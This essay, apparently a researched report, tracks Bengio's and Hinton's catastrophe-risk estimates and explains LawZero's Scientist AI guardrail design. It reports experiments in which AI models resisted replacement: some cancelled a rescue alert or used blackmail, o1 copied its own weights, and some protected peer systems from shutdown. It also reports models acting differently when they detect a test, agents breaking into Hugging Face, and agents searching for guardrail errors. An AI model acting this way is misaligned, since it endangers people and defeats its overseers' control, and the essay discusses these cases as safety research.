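Bengio has dropped his 20 percent estimate, which he last gave in July 2023, and has not replaced it. In April 2026 Rob Wiblin interviewed him for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit. Wiblin said he hadn't seen a p(doom) from Bengio since 2023 and asked whether it had gone up or down. "I'd rather stay out of the p(doom) game," Bengio answered. He didn't point to any later figure, and he doesn't seem to have given one since the interview. Public lists of p(doom) values still show him at 20 percent, dated 2023. Axios gave no figure for him in its September 2026 roundup.

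### Why he stopped giving a number

Bengio told Wiblin that there are no scientific data for calculating such a number, and that giving one would be "making a big commitment about what's going to actually happen". He had doubts even before he began refusing to give a number. In the autumn of 2023 he told Obsolete that it was "hard to be quantitative about these things", because he couldn't simulate human behaviour and future research the way climate scientists simulate the climate. Yet he had given ABC his 20 percent estimate only a few months earlier.

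His reason is not entirely convincing, since someone can estimate the risk at 20 percent without predicting a catastrophe. Bengio has also not entirely stopped estimating, since he went on to describe a large interval in which the probability was "way too high for my taste". He would not say that if he thought the risk was one in a billion. Still, he probably reports what he knows more honestly with a wide interval than with a single figure built from three guesses.

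Other numbers still come up in his interviews, and a hurried reader could take some of them for new estimates.

| Date | Number | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1 percent | A chance of extinction, or of destroyed democracies, that he would call unacceptable |
| April 2026 | 1 percent | A chance "that we all die" that he could not sit and watch |
| April 2026 | 10 percent | A hypothetical chance of AI that rivals people within years, which should be enough to alert politicians |
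| April 2026 | 99.999 percent | How sure people should be that an AI near superintelligence is not deceptive |
| April 2026 | 10<sup>−20</sup> | A risk so small that he would stop worrying |

The 1 percent Bengio gave in 2025 is a limit on the risk he would accept, as was the 0.1 percent he mentioned in 2023. It does not show that his estimate has fallen from the 20 percent he gave in 2023.

Bengio has expressed both optimism and alarm in remarks that give no numbers. In January 2026 he said that his optimism had grown "by a big margin", as Goldman (2026) reported in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*. In September he told the news agency AFP that humanity was "losing control" of AI, according to RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026). He called the destruction of humanity "one extreme" of what could follow but gave no probability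 for it. In November a CBS News headline quoted him as saying "We're racing towards huge dangers".

The most informative of these remarks came in April, when he told Wiblin that people using AI to build a worldwide dictatorship was "probably even more likely" than loss of control, because he now saw a technical way to avoid loss of control. This suggests that he had lowered his probability of a rogue AI, at least relative to a dictatorship. It doesn't show how his overall estimate changed. In 2023 he counted severe damage to democracy as catastrophic, so his 20 percent presumably covered both dangers, and the probability of one could have fallen while the other rose.

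### One interview, two rounds of headlines

Bengio stated the 1 percent limit in an interview with the Wall Street Journal. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported it for Fortune on 1 October 2025 in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*. Bengio said that catastrophes such as extinction, or "even less radical events" such as the destruction of democracies, were so bad that even a 1 percent chance was "not acceptable". He also expected that major risks from AI could begin to appear in five to ten years, and advised people to prepare in case they came sooner.

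The warning of extinction "within 10 years" in the article's full headline went further than what he had said. Major risks could begin in 2032, for instance, without causing any deaths that year. His window is also fairly consistent with his 2023 view that human-level AI had an even chance of arriving within a decade.

Fortune republished Quiroz-Gutierrez's article (2026) on 12 May, with small updates and a note at the end giving the original date. The article kept the five-to-ten-year timeframe, so a reader who missed the note would have placed the danger seven months later than Bengio had. That week The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct* (2026) said that he had "renewed his warning", though it noted that the interview dated from October. Bengio had not renewed the warning, so the two rounds of coverage count as one statement. He gave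 his newer views in the 80,000 Hours interview, published five days before Fortune's reprint, and declined to give a figure.

### Why the exact estimate might not matter

Bengio's argument is that when a loss is large enough, people should act even if it is improbable. A standard way to make this precise is to compare the harm that a measure should prevent with what it costs. The measure is worth taking if

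p × r × L > C,

where p is the probability of the catastrophe, r is the share of that risk the measure removes, L is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C is the cost of the measure. Dividing both sides by r × L gives the bar that p has to clear, which is C ÷ (r × L). The bigger the loss, the lower the bar.

Suppose that strict testing rules would remove a tenth of the risk that AI kills all 8 billion people, but would also slow medical research enough to cause 100,000 deaths. The rules would prevent more expected deaths than they cause if the risk is above 100,000 ÷ (0.1 × 8 billion), or 0.0125 percent. At a risk of 1 percent, they would prevent 8 million expected deaths, and at 20 percent they would prevent 160 million. Hinton, Bengio and the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey, at 5 percent, should therefore all support the rules, and they don't need to settle whose estimate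 is right. LeCun, who put the risk below 0.01 percent, could consistently oppose them.

The exact number matters again when a measure would itself do great harm. If a long ban on advanced AI halved the risk of extinction but caused 100 million deaths by delaying cures for decades, it would save more lives than it lost, in expectation, only if the risk were above 100 million ÷ (0.5 × 8 billion), or 2.5 percent. Someone who puts the risk at 20 percent should want the ban, and someone who puts it at 1 percent should not. Because Bengio declines to give an estimate, his position doesn't settle whether such a ban would be justified.

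Bengio has responded to people who doubt that the risk reaches even 1 percent. He told 80,000 Hours that nobody knows whether it is 0.1, 1 or 90 percent, and that respected people disagree. He thinks decision-makers should therefore admit the uncertainty and act with precaution instead of listening only to people who are reassuring. The arithmetic partly supports him. A minister who is 95 percent sure that there is no risk, but sees a 5 percent chance that the risk is 20 percent, should estimate it at 0.05 × 0.20, or 1 percent. To arrive at a much lower estimate, the minister would have to be nearly certain that Hinton and Bengio are wrong.

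### Precaution without a limit

The obvious worry is that this reasoning could justify almost anything. A flat rule that a 1 percent chance of catastrophe is unacceptable ignores what would be lost by avoiding the risk. It can also contradict itself. If there were a 1 percent chance that only advanced AI could stop a future pandemic from killing everyone, the rule would forbid both building AI and doing without it. Bengio's remark about 10<sup>−20</sup> is worse if taken literally, though he was surely exaggerating. With 8 billion people alive, a risk that small amounts to less than a ten-billionth of one expected death, and no technology could meet that standard.

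Wiblin pressed Bengio on a similar point, saying that many safety researchers think humanity runs a 50 percent risk of disaster and that patching the worst faults in existing systems might bring it down to 10 percent. That would cut the risk by 40 percentage points, while a more ambitious method that took it from 10 percent to zero would cut only 10 more. "Well, in the logarithm domain, it's infinitely better," Bengio replied. He is right that the drop to zero is infinite on a logarithmic scale, but expected deaths are proportional to the probability itself, so on Wiblin's numbers the patches would save four times as many lives as the step from 10 percent to zero.

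He then gave a better answer, that the two efforts don't exclude each other and that the ambitious one would cost a fraction of what companies already spend. That is a claim about C, and the argument has to be settled on C.

Wiblin also said that he might accept 99 percent assurance because AI could reduce other dangers. Bengio answered that his 99.999 percent applied only to deceptive behaviour, but he did not say how much delay he would accept for the extra safety.

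In 2023 he told Obsolete that safety makes up something like 97 percent of the cost of developing a new drug, and that society already accepts such costs in other fields. The comparison shows that people will pay heavily for safety, but safety testing also does harm, since some patients die while waiting for a drug that later passes its tests.

Most of Bengio's requests are limited. He wants governments to spend much more on safety research and to give companies incentives such as legal liability. He most urgently asks companies not to design the next generation of AI with AI systems they can't trust. He also accepts that he may be wrong and says he hopes he is.

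The most demanding measure Bengio has endorsed is a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The Future of Life Institute called for the ban in a statement published on 22 October 2025. Bengio signed it, as did Hinton, who had refused to sign the institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause. Other signatories of the 2025 statement included Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

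The statement contains no probability, and it puts the burden of proof on those who want to build. It is less absolute than "ban" suggests, because its conditions allow the prohibition to end. Its drawbacks therefore depend on how long scientists would take to agree. LeCun and Hinton disagree so much that this could take a very long time, and whether to support the prohibition would then again depend on the estimate that Bengio no longer gives.

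### From thought experiments to tests

Bengio argued mostly from hypothetical cases and analogies in 2023, but he now argues mainly from what AI systems have done. When he told the World Economic Forum that an AI might resist being replaced by a newer version, he added, "we already see that happening". In June 2026 he listed lying and self-preservation among behaviours seen across the leading models, according to *AI Scientist Bengio on Engineering Safer Agents* (2026). In another interview that month, *AI Scientist Bengio* (2026), he said that companies were building systems "that we don't know how to control".

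His starkest example came in the October 2025 interview, when he said that in some circumstances an AI that must choose between its goals and a human life "might choose the death of the human". He named no study, but the description fits an experiment that Anthropic published in June 2025. Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies control of email at a fictional firm, where each model learned that an executive planned to replace it. In the most extreme version, the executive was stuck in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert that would bring help. Most of the models canceled it at least some of the time. In a milder version, the models could blackmail the executive over an affair, and those most prone to it did so in 96 percent of runs.

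No real person was in danger, and the researchers had deliberately removed most of the harmless options. The experiment therefore shows that models can act this way under pressure, but not how often they would in ordinary use. Bengio stayed within that limit by saying "in some circumstances" and "might". The Next Web dropped the "might" and reported that the AI "chose" the death.

Bengio has also cited a test in which a model learned that it would be replaced and secretly copied itself to the system where the new version would run. This resembles work published in December 2024 by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The researchers gave a model a goal, then let it find a memo about its replacement and apparent access to its own weights. OpenAI's o1 tried to copy the weights in about 2 percent of runs. The 2 and 96 percent figures come from different models in different set-ups,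 so neither measures a general tendency of AI.

By April 2026 Bengio could cite a newer finding that models had disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AI systems from being shut down, which researchers call peer-preservation. He thinks this is hard to explain through subgoals, because it isn't clear how saving another system helps a model finish its own task. But protecting others is very human, and models first learn by imitating human writing. He therefore suspects that they pick up drives such as self-preservation from people, before anyone trains them to pursue goals. His 2023 account did not include this cause, and he presents it as likely, not proven.

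The idea that models imitate people also helps Bengio's critics, because a model may only be playing a part in a story that the researchers wrote. Wiblin answered that a model playing a part could still do real damage. That is correct for a model with real powers, but it leaves open how often a model would play that part outside a test. Bengio accepts that researchers need better experiments, in which the AI is clearly not responding to a request to misbehave.

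He also warns that the most advanced models can tell when someone is testing them and behave differently, "presumably" to preserve themselves. Anthropic's experiment offers some support for the claim that models detect tests and change their behavior. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation seemed real, but in under 7 percent of those in which it wrote that it was probably in a test. The motive is much less certain, since a model might also behave well in a test because training rewarded it for doing so.

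This evidence makes it harder to dismiss statement C in Bengio's 2023 formula, that someone will make a powerful AI autonomous and dangerously misaligned. It has much less to do with statement D, that existing defences would prevent a catastrophe. An event outside the laboratory bears on D more directly. OpenAI disclosed that in July 2026 a swarm of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, without authorisation. Bengio told AFP that such autonomous action was the central threat, and warned of agents able to "enter any company". One company's defences had failed, but the breach fell far short of a catastrophe. In September Axios reported that AI would still have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown before it could threaten humanity.

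## LawZero and Scientist AI: Bengio's proposed technical remedy

Bengio's technical answer to the risk is Scientist AI, a design for a system that would estimate what is true without having goals of its own. He is developing it at LawZero, a nonprofit research organisation in Montreal that he launched on 3 June 2025. In its launch statement, LawZero (2025) said that he founded it because the most advanced models were developing deception, self-preservation and other dangerous behaviours, and that its researchers would put safety ahead of commercial demands.

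### A small laboratory

LawZero began with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). Its donors included Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* puts the launch funding at $40 million without naming the currency. The two figures roughly agree if the second is in Canadian dollars. Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025) reported that the team would first work on a guardrail, a system that checks what AI agents propose to do.

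The Gates Foundation had joined the backers by January 2026. In April, Wiblin said he had seen a total of about $100 million, and Bengio corrected him, saying LawZero had raised about US$35 million from philanthropy. Bengio was negotiating with several governments and expected to reach hundreds of millions "pretty soon".

In January LawZero also announced a board chaired by Maria Eitel, the founder of the Nike Foundation. The other members include Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Bengio wanted the board's help with nontechnical decisions, such as whom to work with and how to share results, because he thinks even a safe method could become "a tool of domination".

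Two long papers explain the design. The first, from February 2025, predates LawZero and uses no equations. The second is a formal safety argument dated 14 July 2026, and 10 of its 16 authors list LawZero as an affiliation.

### Where unwanted goals come from

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that an AI needs three things to escape human control: intelligence, goals and some means of acting on the world. A person with locked-in syndrome may be brilliant but cannot move, so cannot carry out a plan. A chess program has the goal of winning but no knowledge beyond chess. Removing any one of the three should prevent most ways of losing control. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and its only action would be to give probabilities.

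Current AI has all three, and Bengio thinks that both main stages of its training give it goals that nobody chose. In the first stage, a model learns to continue text that people wrote, and it may pick up their drives. In the second stage, called reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for answers that people like or for finishing tasks, but the reward is only a stand-in for what the developers want. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the problem with a story, probably untrue, about a nail factory that made huge numbers of tiny, useless nails when its quota was set by number and a few enormous ones when it was set by weight.

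More capable systems are better at finding such loopholes, and the extreme case is wireheading, which Bengio warned of in 2023. He told 80,000 Hours that he once showed a meeting of reinforcement learning researchers a slide with only the words "Reinforcement learning is evil". In September 2026, after a summer of security incidents, Bengio wrote in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that agents had "coordinated toward goals nobody had specified".

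The argument that an AI needs goals to be dangerous applies only to harm that the AI itself initiates. A predictor with no goals could still tell a terrorist which virus would spread fastest. Bengio accepts this and treats misuse as a separate problem. Unlike Hinton, who wants to make AI care about people, Bengio wants the core of the system to have no goals.

### A machine for estimating what is true

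Scientist AI centres on a neural network that takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Given the claim that a certain supplement cures migraine, Bengio's predictor would return a number, such as 0.02, whereas an ordinary language model asked about the supplement writes what a person might plausibly reply.

The network needs training data that marks the difference between what people say and what is true. LawZero would use much the same text as other developers but label nearly all of it as "communication acts", records that a certain person wrote a certain thing at a certain time. It would label a small part as fact: computer-checked mathematical proofs, program outputs, and scientific measurements. For each recorded claim, training would also require the network to estimate the probability that the claim is true, since its truth is one possible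 reason someone made it. If many people write that the Earth is flat, the network should find, given its other data, that a shared false belief explains their words better than a flat Earth does.

Suppose the data contain ten enthusiastic web pages about the migraine supplement and one clinical trial that found no benefit. Say that 10 percent of such supplements work. If this one works, there is a 60 percent chance of seeing ten such pages and a 10 percent chance of a trial that finds nothing. If it doesn't work, the chance of the pages is still 30 percent, because sellers advertise, and the chance of the disappointing trial is 90 percent. Treating the pages and the trial as separate pieces of evidence, the network compares

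works: 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.006

does not work: 0.90 × 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.243

The probability that the supplement works is 0.006 ÷ (0.006 + 0.243), or about 2.4 percent. A system that imitated the text, which contains ten recommendations and one dissent, would usually recommend the supplement.

This is Bayesian reasoning. Each explanation starts with a prior, its weight before the evidence, and the network multiplies that by how well the explanation predicts the data. In Bengio's design, the prior favours short explanations by halving an explanation's weight for every extra bit needed to write it down. An ideal Bayesian predictor answers a question by averaging the answers of all the explanations according to their final weights. Nobody can list every explanation, so the network has to learn to approximate that average.

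The training objective, the score that training tries to improve, therefore has to be best when the network gives exactly these probabilities. Weather forecasters graded with the logarithmic score, for example, do best by reporting honest probabilities. If it rains on 30 percent of days like this one, a forecaster who says 30 percent gets an average penalty of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for saying 50 percent and 0.76 for saying 10 percent. LawZero's objective is more complicated because it also has to make the network's explanations agree with one another, but it also has a single best solution, the Bayesian predictor. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring the network closer to that solution, whereas they think it makes current systems better at deceiving people.

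"Honest" here means only that the predictor's estimates reflect its data and its prior. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, even an ideal predictor will report a low risk.

The network must also have no preference about what happens after it answers. Bengio compares it to a climate model, which makes the same forecast even if people will do something stupid in response. An "oracle" trained by rewarding accurate predictions, as earlier researchers had imagined, could earn more reward by making the world easier to predict. It might lie to get more computers or, in Bengio's grimmest example, get people to kill each other. His network would learn only from a fixed set of past data, and its training wouldn't depend on the effects of its answers. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call this condition consequence-invariance in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*.

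### Blocking a dangerous action

LawZero's first practical aim is to use such a predictor to screen an AI agent's actions. The agent proposes an action, the predictor estimates the probability that the action would cause harm, and a simple program blocks it if the estimate is above a set limit.

Imagine an agent that runs the computers of a water company and proposes to install a software update on the pumps. The limit is 1 percent. The predictor finds two explanations for the file. It gives 90 percent to the file being genuine, in which case the chance of serious harm is 0.1 percent, and 10 percent to somebody having tampered with it, in which case the chance is 30 percent. The estimate is

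0.90 × 0.001 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.0309, or about 3.1 percent,

so the program blocks the update. A system that settled on the likeliest explanation would have reported 0.1 percent and let it through. This is the safety advantage that Bengio and colleagues see in averaging over explanations. Ordinary training can leave a network relying on one good explanation when another fits the data just as well.

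The company then checks the file's digital signature. A genuine file always passes, and a tampered one passes one time in 20. If the file passes, the weights become 0.90 for genuine and 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 for tampered, or about 99.4 and 0.6 percent after rescaling. The estimated risk falls to 0.27 percent and the update goes ahead. Bengio also wants the network to report how uncertain its estimate is. If the estimate were 0.27 percent but the true risk could be as high as 2 percent, a cautious program would still block the update.

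Because doing nothing can also cause harm, the program in the 2026 version of the design compares the odds of harm if the system acts with the odds if it doesn't. Suppose that leaving the pumps without the update carries a 0.2 percent risk. Installing it multiplies the odds of harm by about 16 before the signature check and by about 1.3 afterwards. A rule that forbids more than tripling the odds would again block the update before the check and allow it afterwards. Unlike a flat limit, it could also permit a risky repair when the alternative is just as dangerous.

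The predictor treats the meaning of "harm" the same way. If the company's rule is to avoid endangering the public, it may be unclear whether cutting off the water for an hour counts. The 2025 paper proposes that the guardrail reject an action that breaks the rule under any plausible reading. Bengio considers this more practical than approaches that need a mathematical definition of harm, which he thinks nobody can write for questions about people and society.

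He leaves the limit to society, since it depends on the kind of harm and on how much risk people will accept. It also has to depend on how many actions the agent takes. If each action carries an independent 0.27 percent risk of causing a disaster, an agent that takes 1,000 actions has about a 93 percent chance of causing at least one.

### What Bengio has proved and tested

The 2026 paper proves a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause a given harm more often than a set threshold even with the guardrail in place:

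chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R describes networks before training, when their connections are set at random. If all possible networks are grouped by their score on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group. C is the largest factor by which training could raise that share.

R should be tiny if the harm requires many coordinated mistakes. Suppose a plot succeeds only if the predictor underrates the danger of 40 separate actions, and a random network has a one in ten chance of underrating each. If the mistakes are independent, R is 10<sup>−40</sup>. Even if training made dangerous networks a million times more common, the chance would be only 10<sup>−34</sup>. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guarantee protects against anything a randomly initialised network could achieve only by incredible luck.

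But mistakes need not be independent. A single bias, such as underrating every danger that involves software, could produce all 40 at once, and C would be enormous if training happened to encourage that bias. Bengio and colleagues argue that C is small because nothing in the training rewards harm. Their argument is reasonable, but they have not measured C for a real network, and how reassuring the theorem is depends on the values of C and R.

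They also acknowledge that the theorem does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, people who misuse the predictor, users who craft questions to trick it, or several predictors working together. They list what the data-labelling system must do but do not provide a finished program for it.

In April 2026 the experiments were still mostly plans. LawZero intended to train small models from scratch, with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, and compare each with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data. It also planned to continue training a larger existing model with the new objective. If Bengio is right, that model should become steadily less deceptive in tests as the extra training goes on, without losing ability.

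The only finding Bengio reported was that most of the freely available models LawZero tried did worse on standard ability tests after a little extra training of any kind. He took this as a sign that their developers had trained them to do well on those particular tests. A fall in the scores would therefore not show that honesty makes a model less capable, so LawZero needs other ways to measure ability. Bengio and colleagues also noted in 2025 that researchers had so far used the techniques behind the design only for theories that covered narrow subjects and were short enough for a network much smaller than the leading models to write out.

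### Could the predictor acquire goals?

A predictor that people trust can change events by announcing its forecasts. Suppose voters believe it so completely that whichever candidate it names will win. Either forecast would then be correct, and the predictor would decide the election by picking one. Bengio's solution is to include the announcement in the question. The predictor estimates what would happen if the system published a given forecast, a question with only one answer, and a separate program that people can inspect decides what to publish. The network no longer makes the choice, but someone still has to write a rule for choosing between two forecasts that would each come true.

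Another worry is that the network might adopt an explanation of the world that contains a hidden schemer. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that describing a schemer takes extra bits. Ten bits would cut the explanation's prior weight by a factor of 1,024, and an elaborate agenda would need many more. This defence is weak by itself, because with billions of pieces of training data, an explanation that predicts the data even slightly better can overcome a penalty of that size. The researchers also argue that planning a takeover would use up computing power that the network needs for accurate predictions, and they acknowledge that the threat needs more research.

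The network might also encode beliefs that it cannot express in words, so nobody could query it about them. Bengio accepts that his design solves only part of this problem. He can query the network about any statement in ordinary language, but a dangerous tendency might exist only in the strengths of its connections. The 2026 paper relies on the theorem for such cases, because the tendency would still have to produce a coordinated pattern of wrong answers about danger.

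LawZero can follow the consequence-invariance rule in its own laboratory, but a company that adopted the design would be constantly tempted to break it. The rule forbids choosing between two versions of the predictor by how well each performed after release, which is how businesses normally improve their products. If a company kept whichever version its customers preferred, it would again be rewarding the predictor for pleasing people.

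### Turning it into an agent

Anyone could turn an honest predictor into an agent with a short program that repeatedly queries it for the action most likely to achieve some goal, carries out that action and reports the result back. The 2025 paper treats this as a danger that guardrails, security and laws must contain. By April 2026, Bengio had made building an agent this way part of his plan. He told Wiblin that he could have explained his idea better, because he had stressed the lack of agency while the world was demanding agents. His later aim is an agent that queries the predictor for how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal.

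A guardrail is vulnerable because an agent searches for actions that pass its check, including those that pass by mistake. If a guardrail wrongly approves one dangerous plan in 1,000, an agent that considers 10,000 dangerous plans would find about ten that pass. Bengio agrees that no guardrail could withstand a fully hostile agent. He proposes using one network as both agent and guardrail, and training it so that the agent never learns to favour actions where the guardrail is unsure. This could work for an agent that LawZero trains itself, but it would not protect a guardrail attached to another company's agent, which is the use Bengio wants to see first.

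Bengio said in April that the same mathematics could give the agent the same kind of guarantee. The July paper proves its result only for the predictor and leaves agents built on the predictor to other work. He also concedes that somebody who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail or tell the system to "fend for yourself". He proposes to counter this with international agreements under which countries would build advanced AI safely, share its benefits and promise not to use it to dominate others.

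### Would it work, and in time?

*Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026), the summary 80,000 Hours posted with the interview, mentions critics who expect the approach to be less solid in practice than in theory and fear it will arrive too late to matter.

The method may work poorly on subjects in which hardly anything is certain. The network would learn to recognize facts mostly from mathematics, programs and scientific data, but the guardrail would have to judge human intentions and politics. Wiblin could imagine the method carrying over well to psychology, but also "completely falling apart". Bengio answered that it would fail safely, by giving probabilities far from 0 and 1. That is true only if the network can detect when a question is beyond what it has learned. Even then, a guardrail that put the risk of every unfamiliar action at 30 percent would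 block nearly all of them, and a company in a hurry would switch it off.

It is also unclear how capable the guardrail must be. The 2025 paper requires it to be at least as capable as the AI it checks. In April Bengio said it would need less computing power because it specialises in predicting harm. Both statements can be right if judging a plan is easier than making one. Judging is often easier, but this is least likely when the harm lies in a detail that only a more capable system would notice.

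The strongest guarantees require training a full-sized model from scratch, which would cost billions of dollars, more than LawZero can pay. Wiblin put the leading companies' combined spending at hundreds of billions. Adding an equally capable guardrail to an existing agent would roughly double the computing bill. Bengio argues that Scientist AI is affordable because it changes only the training objective and the form of the data, so it can use the same kinds of network that other developers use and benefit from most of their improvements. He expects it to be more capable than current models because it would have to reason in steps that it can check.

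Wiblin asked why, in that case, the companies weren't already investing in it. Bengio replied that they did not really understand it, partly because he had not yet published the mathematics, and that competition left them no attention for a different method. The first reason no longer applies, since the paper came out in the summer. If the companies still show no interest after LawZero has good experimental results, the reason must be either competition or doubt about the method.

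Bengio wants what he calls an "anytime" plan, one that would be useful whenever the danger arrives. The first step would be a rough guardrail, made by retraining an existing model, which would lack the mathematical guarantee. He hopes it would reduce the risk enough to allow time to build the agent, which he said might take "more years than months". If the companies will not pay for the full version, he suggests that a group of governments could. This order is sensible, but by 2026 the leading companies already had capable agents in wide use, so the part of the plan with the best guarantees is the most likely to be late.

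### "By a big margin"

In January 2026 Bengio told Goldman that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. Three years earlier he had felt "desperate", with "no notion of how we could fix the problem". Now he was "very confident" that researchers could build AI without hidden goals. He thought they could do this "in a reasonable number of years", perhaps before misaligned systems became powerful enough to cause terrible problems. He admitted that few people who focus on catastrophic risk shared his view. In April he attributed his new optimism mainly to about eight months of mathematical work, which had turned his intuitions into precise conditions.

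Bengio gave no probability of catastrophe in the January interview, for either before or after the change, and none can be inferred from what he said. His confidence was about whether a safe design is possible. The risk also depends on whether companies adopt it in time and on what people do with AI that obeys them. Suppose someone puts the risk of losing control at 20 percent if no solution comes into use, and the chance that companies would adopt a working solution in time at 10 percent. If that person's confidence that a solution exists rises from 20 to 80 percent, the chance that one exists and is adopted in time rises from 2 to 8 percent, and the risk falls from 19.6 to 18.4 percent. With a 90 percent chance of adoption, the same increase in confidence would cut the risk from 16.4 to 5.6 percent.

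Bengio has not said how likely he thinks adoption is, but he was not waiting for the companies to change their minds. In an open letter published by Transformer on 8 October 2026, Bengio (2026) addressed the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. "Week after week, we see new and amplified harms from leading models," he wrote. His advice, given in the headline, was that anyone who puts safety first should leave the companies building them.

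## Hinton in 2025 and 2026: the same range over a shorter period

Unlike Bengio, Hinton has kept giving numbers. Every figure he gave or accepted in 2025 and 2026 lies between 10 and 20 percent, the range he had given the BBC's *Today* programme in December 2024. But the period his estimates cover has tended to shrink, from 30 years in early 2024 to 20 years in July 2025 and ten years in September 2026. He may therefore have become more worried even though his percentage has not changed. He also has a new idea about how people might survive, and since July 2026 he has been able to cite real break-ins by AI agents.

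### From a "wild guess" to 20 percent in 20 years

In April 2025 Hinton told CBS that there was a "sort of 10% to 20% chance that these things will take over". Fortune reported that he called this a "wild guess" and regretted agreeing with Elon Musk. He was more confident about a wider range, saying that the probability was very likely more than 1 percent and less than 99 percent, and that "pretty much all the experts" could agree on that. LeCun's estimate from a year earlier, below 0.01 percent, falls outside that range.

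The CBS figure is for AI taking control, which need not kill anyone. It has no time limit, since CBS News wrote only that AI would "eventually" take control. Two months later, in the podcast interview where he called 10 to 20 percent "just gut", Hinton was talking about AI wiping people out. Both statements could be true if he meant 20 percent for a takeover and 10 percent for extinction, but he more likely did not separate the two events.

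On 9 July 2025, Nicholas Thompson, who had also interviewed Hinton the year before, spoke with him in a session that Digital Watch transcribed as "Are we creating alien beings?". Thompson said that Hinton's public comments seemed to put the risk of "something catastrophic happening to humanity" at about 20 percent in the next 20 years, and asked whether that was correct. "More or less, yes," Hinton answered. Thompson had supplied both numbers. Hinton had usually given 10 to 20 percent, with a period of 30 years or none, so Thompson may have remembered the top of the range and the wrong period. Hinton didn't correct him, which suggests only that 20 years did not seem wrong to him.

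Within a few sentences, Hinton also accepted the same number for an unspecified catastrophe and for the death of everyone. He had compared AI to a cute tiger cub that its owner should worry about because it will grow up. Thompson asked whether the tiger had a 20 percent chance of eating its owner, and then whether it might eat 20 percent of the people in the room instead. They settled on a 20 percent chance that it "devours all of us".

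### Newsnight and the shrinking window

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who trained new models at Anthropic, resigned and publicly warned about the race to build superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The next day Victoria Derbyshire, a presenter of the BBC's *Newsnight*, asked Hinton whether he believed that estimate.

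Hinton replied that "a 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me" and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate" (The News International, *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning*, 2026). *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him in a slightly different word order but gives the same figure. The News International also reported that Hinton had endorsed a probability of "over 10%", but that was Hubinger's claim, and Hinton's quoted estimate was 10%.

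Calling a 10 percent estimate "not unreasonable" is weaker than making that estimate, because someone whose own figure was 5 or 25 percent could say the same. Hinton did reject a figure as low as 1 percent, which he said would be silly. This remark comes from a Chinese version of a Business Insider report, 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), so his exact English words may differ.

The same report has the clearest sign of a change. Hinton said that he used to think in terms of 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or even less, and that other people expected it much sooner. He was probably talking about the arrival of machines smarter than people, although his quoted words do not name an event and the article presents the figures as the time until a catastrophe. The first range is the same one he gave the New York Times in 2023 as his earlier estimate for such machines,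 and the second is close to the 5 to 20 years he was giving in 2024.

Hinton's forecast did not shorten with each new product. In July 2025 he worried that the futurist Ray Kurzweil might be right to expect superintelligence by 2029. OpenAI then released GPT-5, which disappointed him. When he used it, he got a reply that Geoffrey Hinton had not won a Nobel Prize and that he must be thinking of the Turing Award. He described the exchange late that year in an interview at T-EDGE, a technology conference, published as TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. In the same interview he still thought superintelligent AI would come "even sooner than I expected", because of the money and the number of clever people going into it.

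### The autumn of 2026

Five weeks after *Newsnight*, the reported estimate again covered a longer period. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026), an account of an interview that the Guardian ran on 13 October, puts Hinton's estimate of the risk of human extinction "in the coming decades" at 10 to 20 percent. Constantin gives this as background rather than quoting him. A longer Chinese account, 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), presents it as something he told the newspaper. In reply to criticism from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, Hinton said he was not predicting anything specific.

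Hinton gave no percentage in his November statements. He gave another Guardian interview on 3 November, according to 新浪网's *AI教父”最新警告* (2026). Around the same time, TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off never developing* quoted him as saying that people might have been better off without the technology. At T-EDGE a year earlier, he had said that he would make the same choices again given what he knew at the start of his career. The later remark is gloomier but doesn't contradict the earlier one, because it concerns how things may turn out rather than what he knew then.

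In the Channel 4 News piece *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, Kennedy (2026) asked Hinton whether AI could exterminate mankind. "I think there is a significant chance of that," he said. He added that people could still do a lot to prevent it but were not putting nearly enough effort into working out how to "share the planet with a super-intelligent AI".

| Date | Where | Figure | Event | Period |
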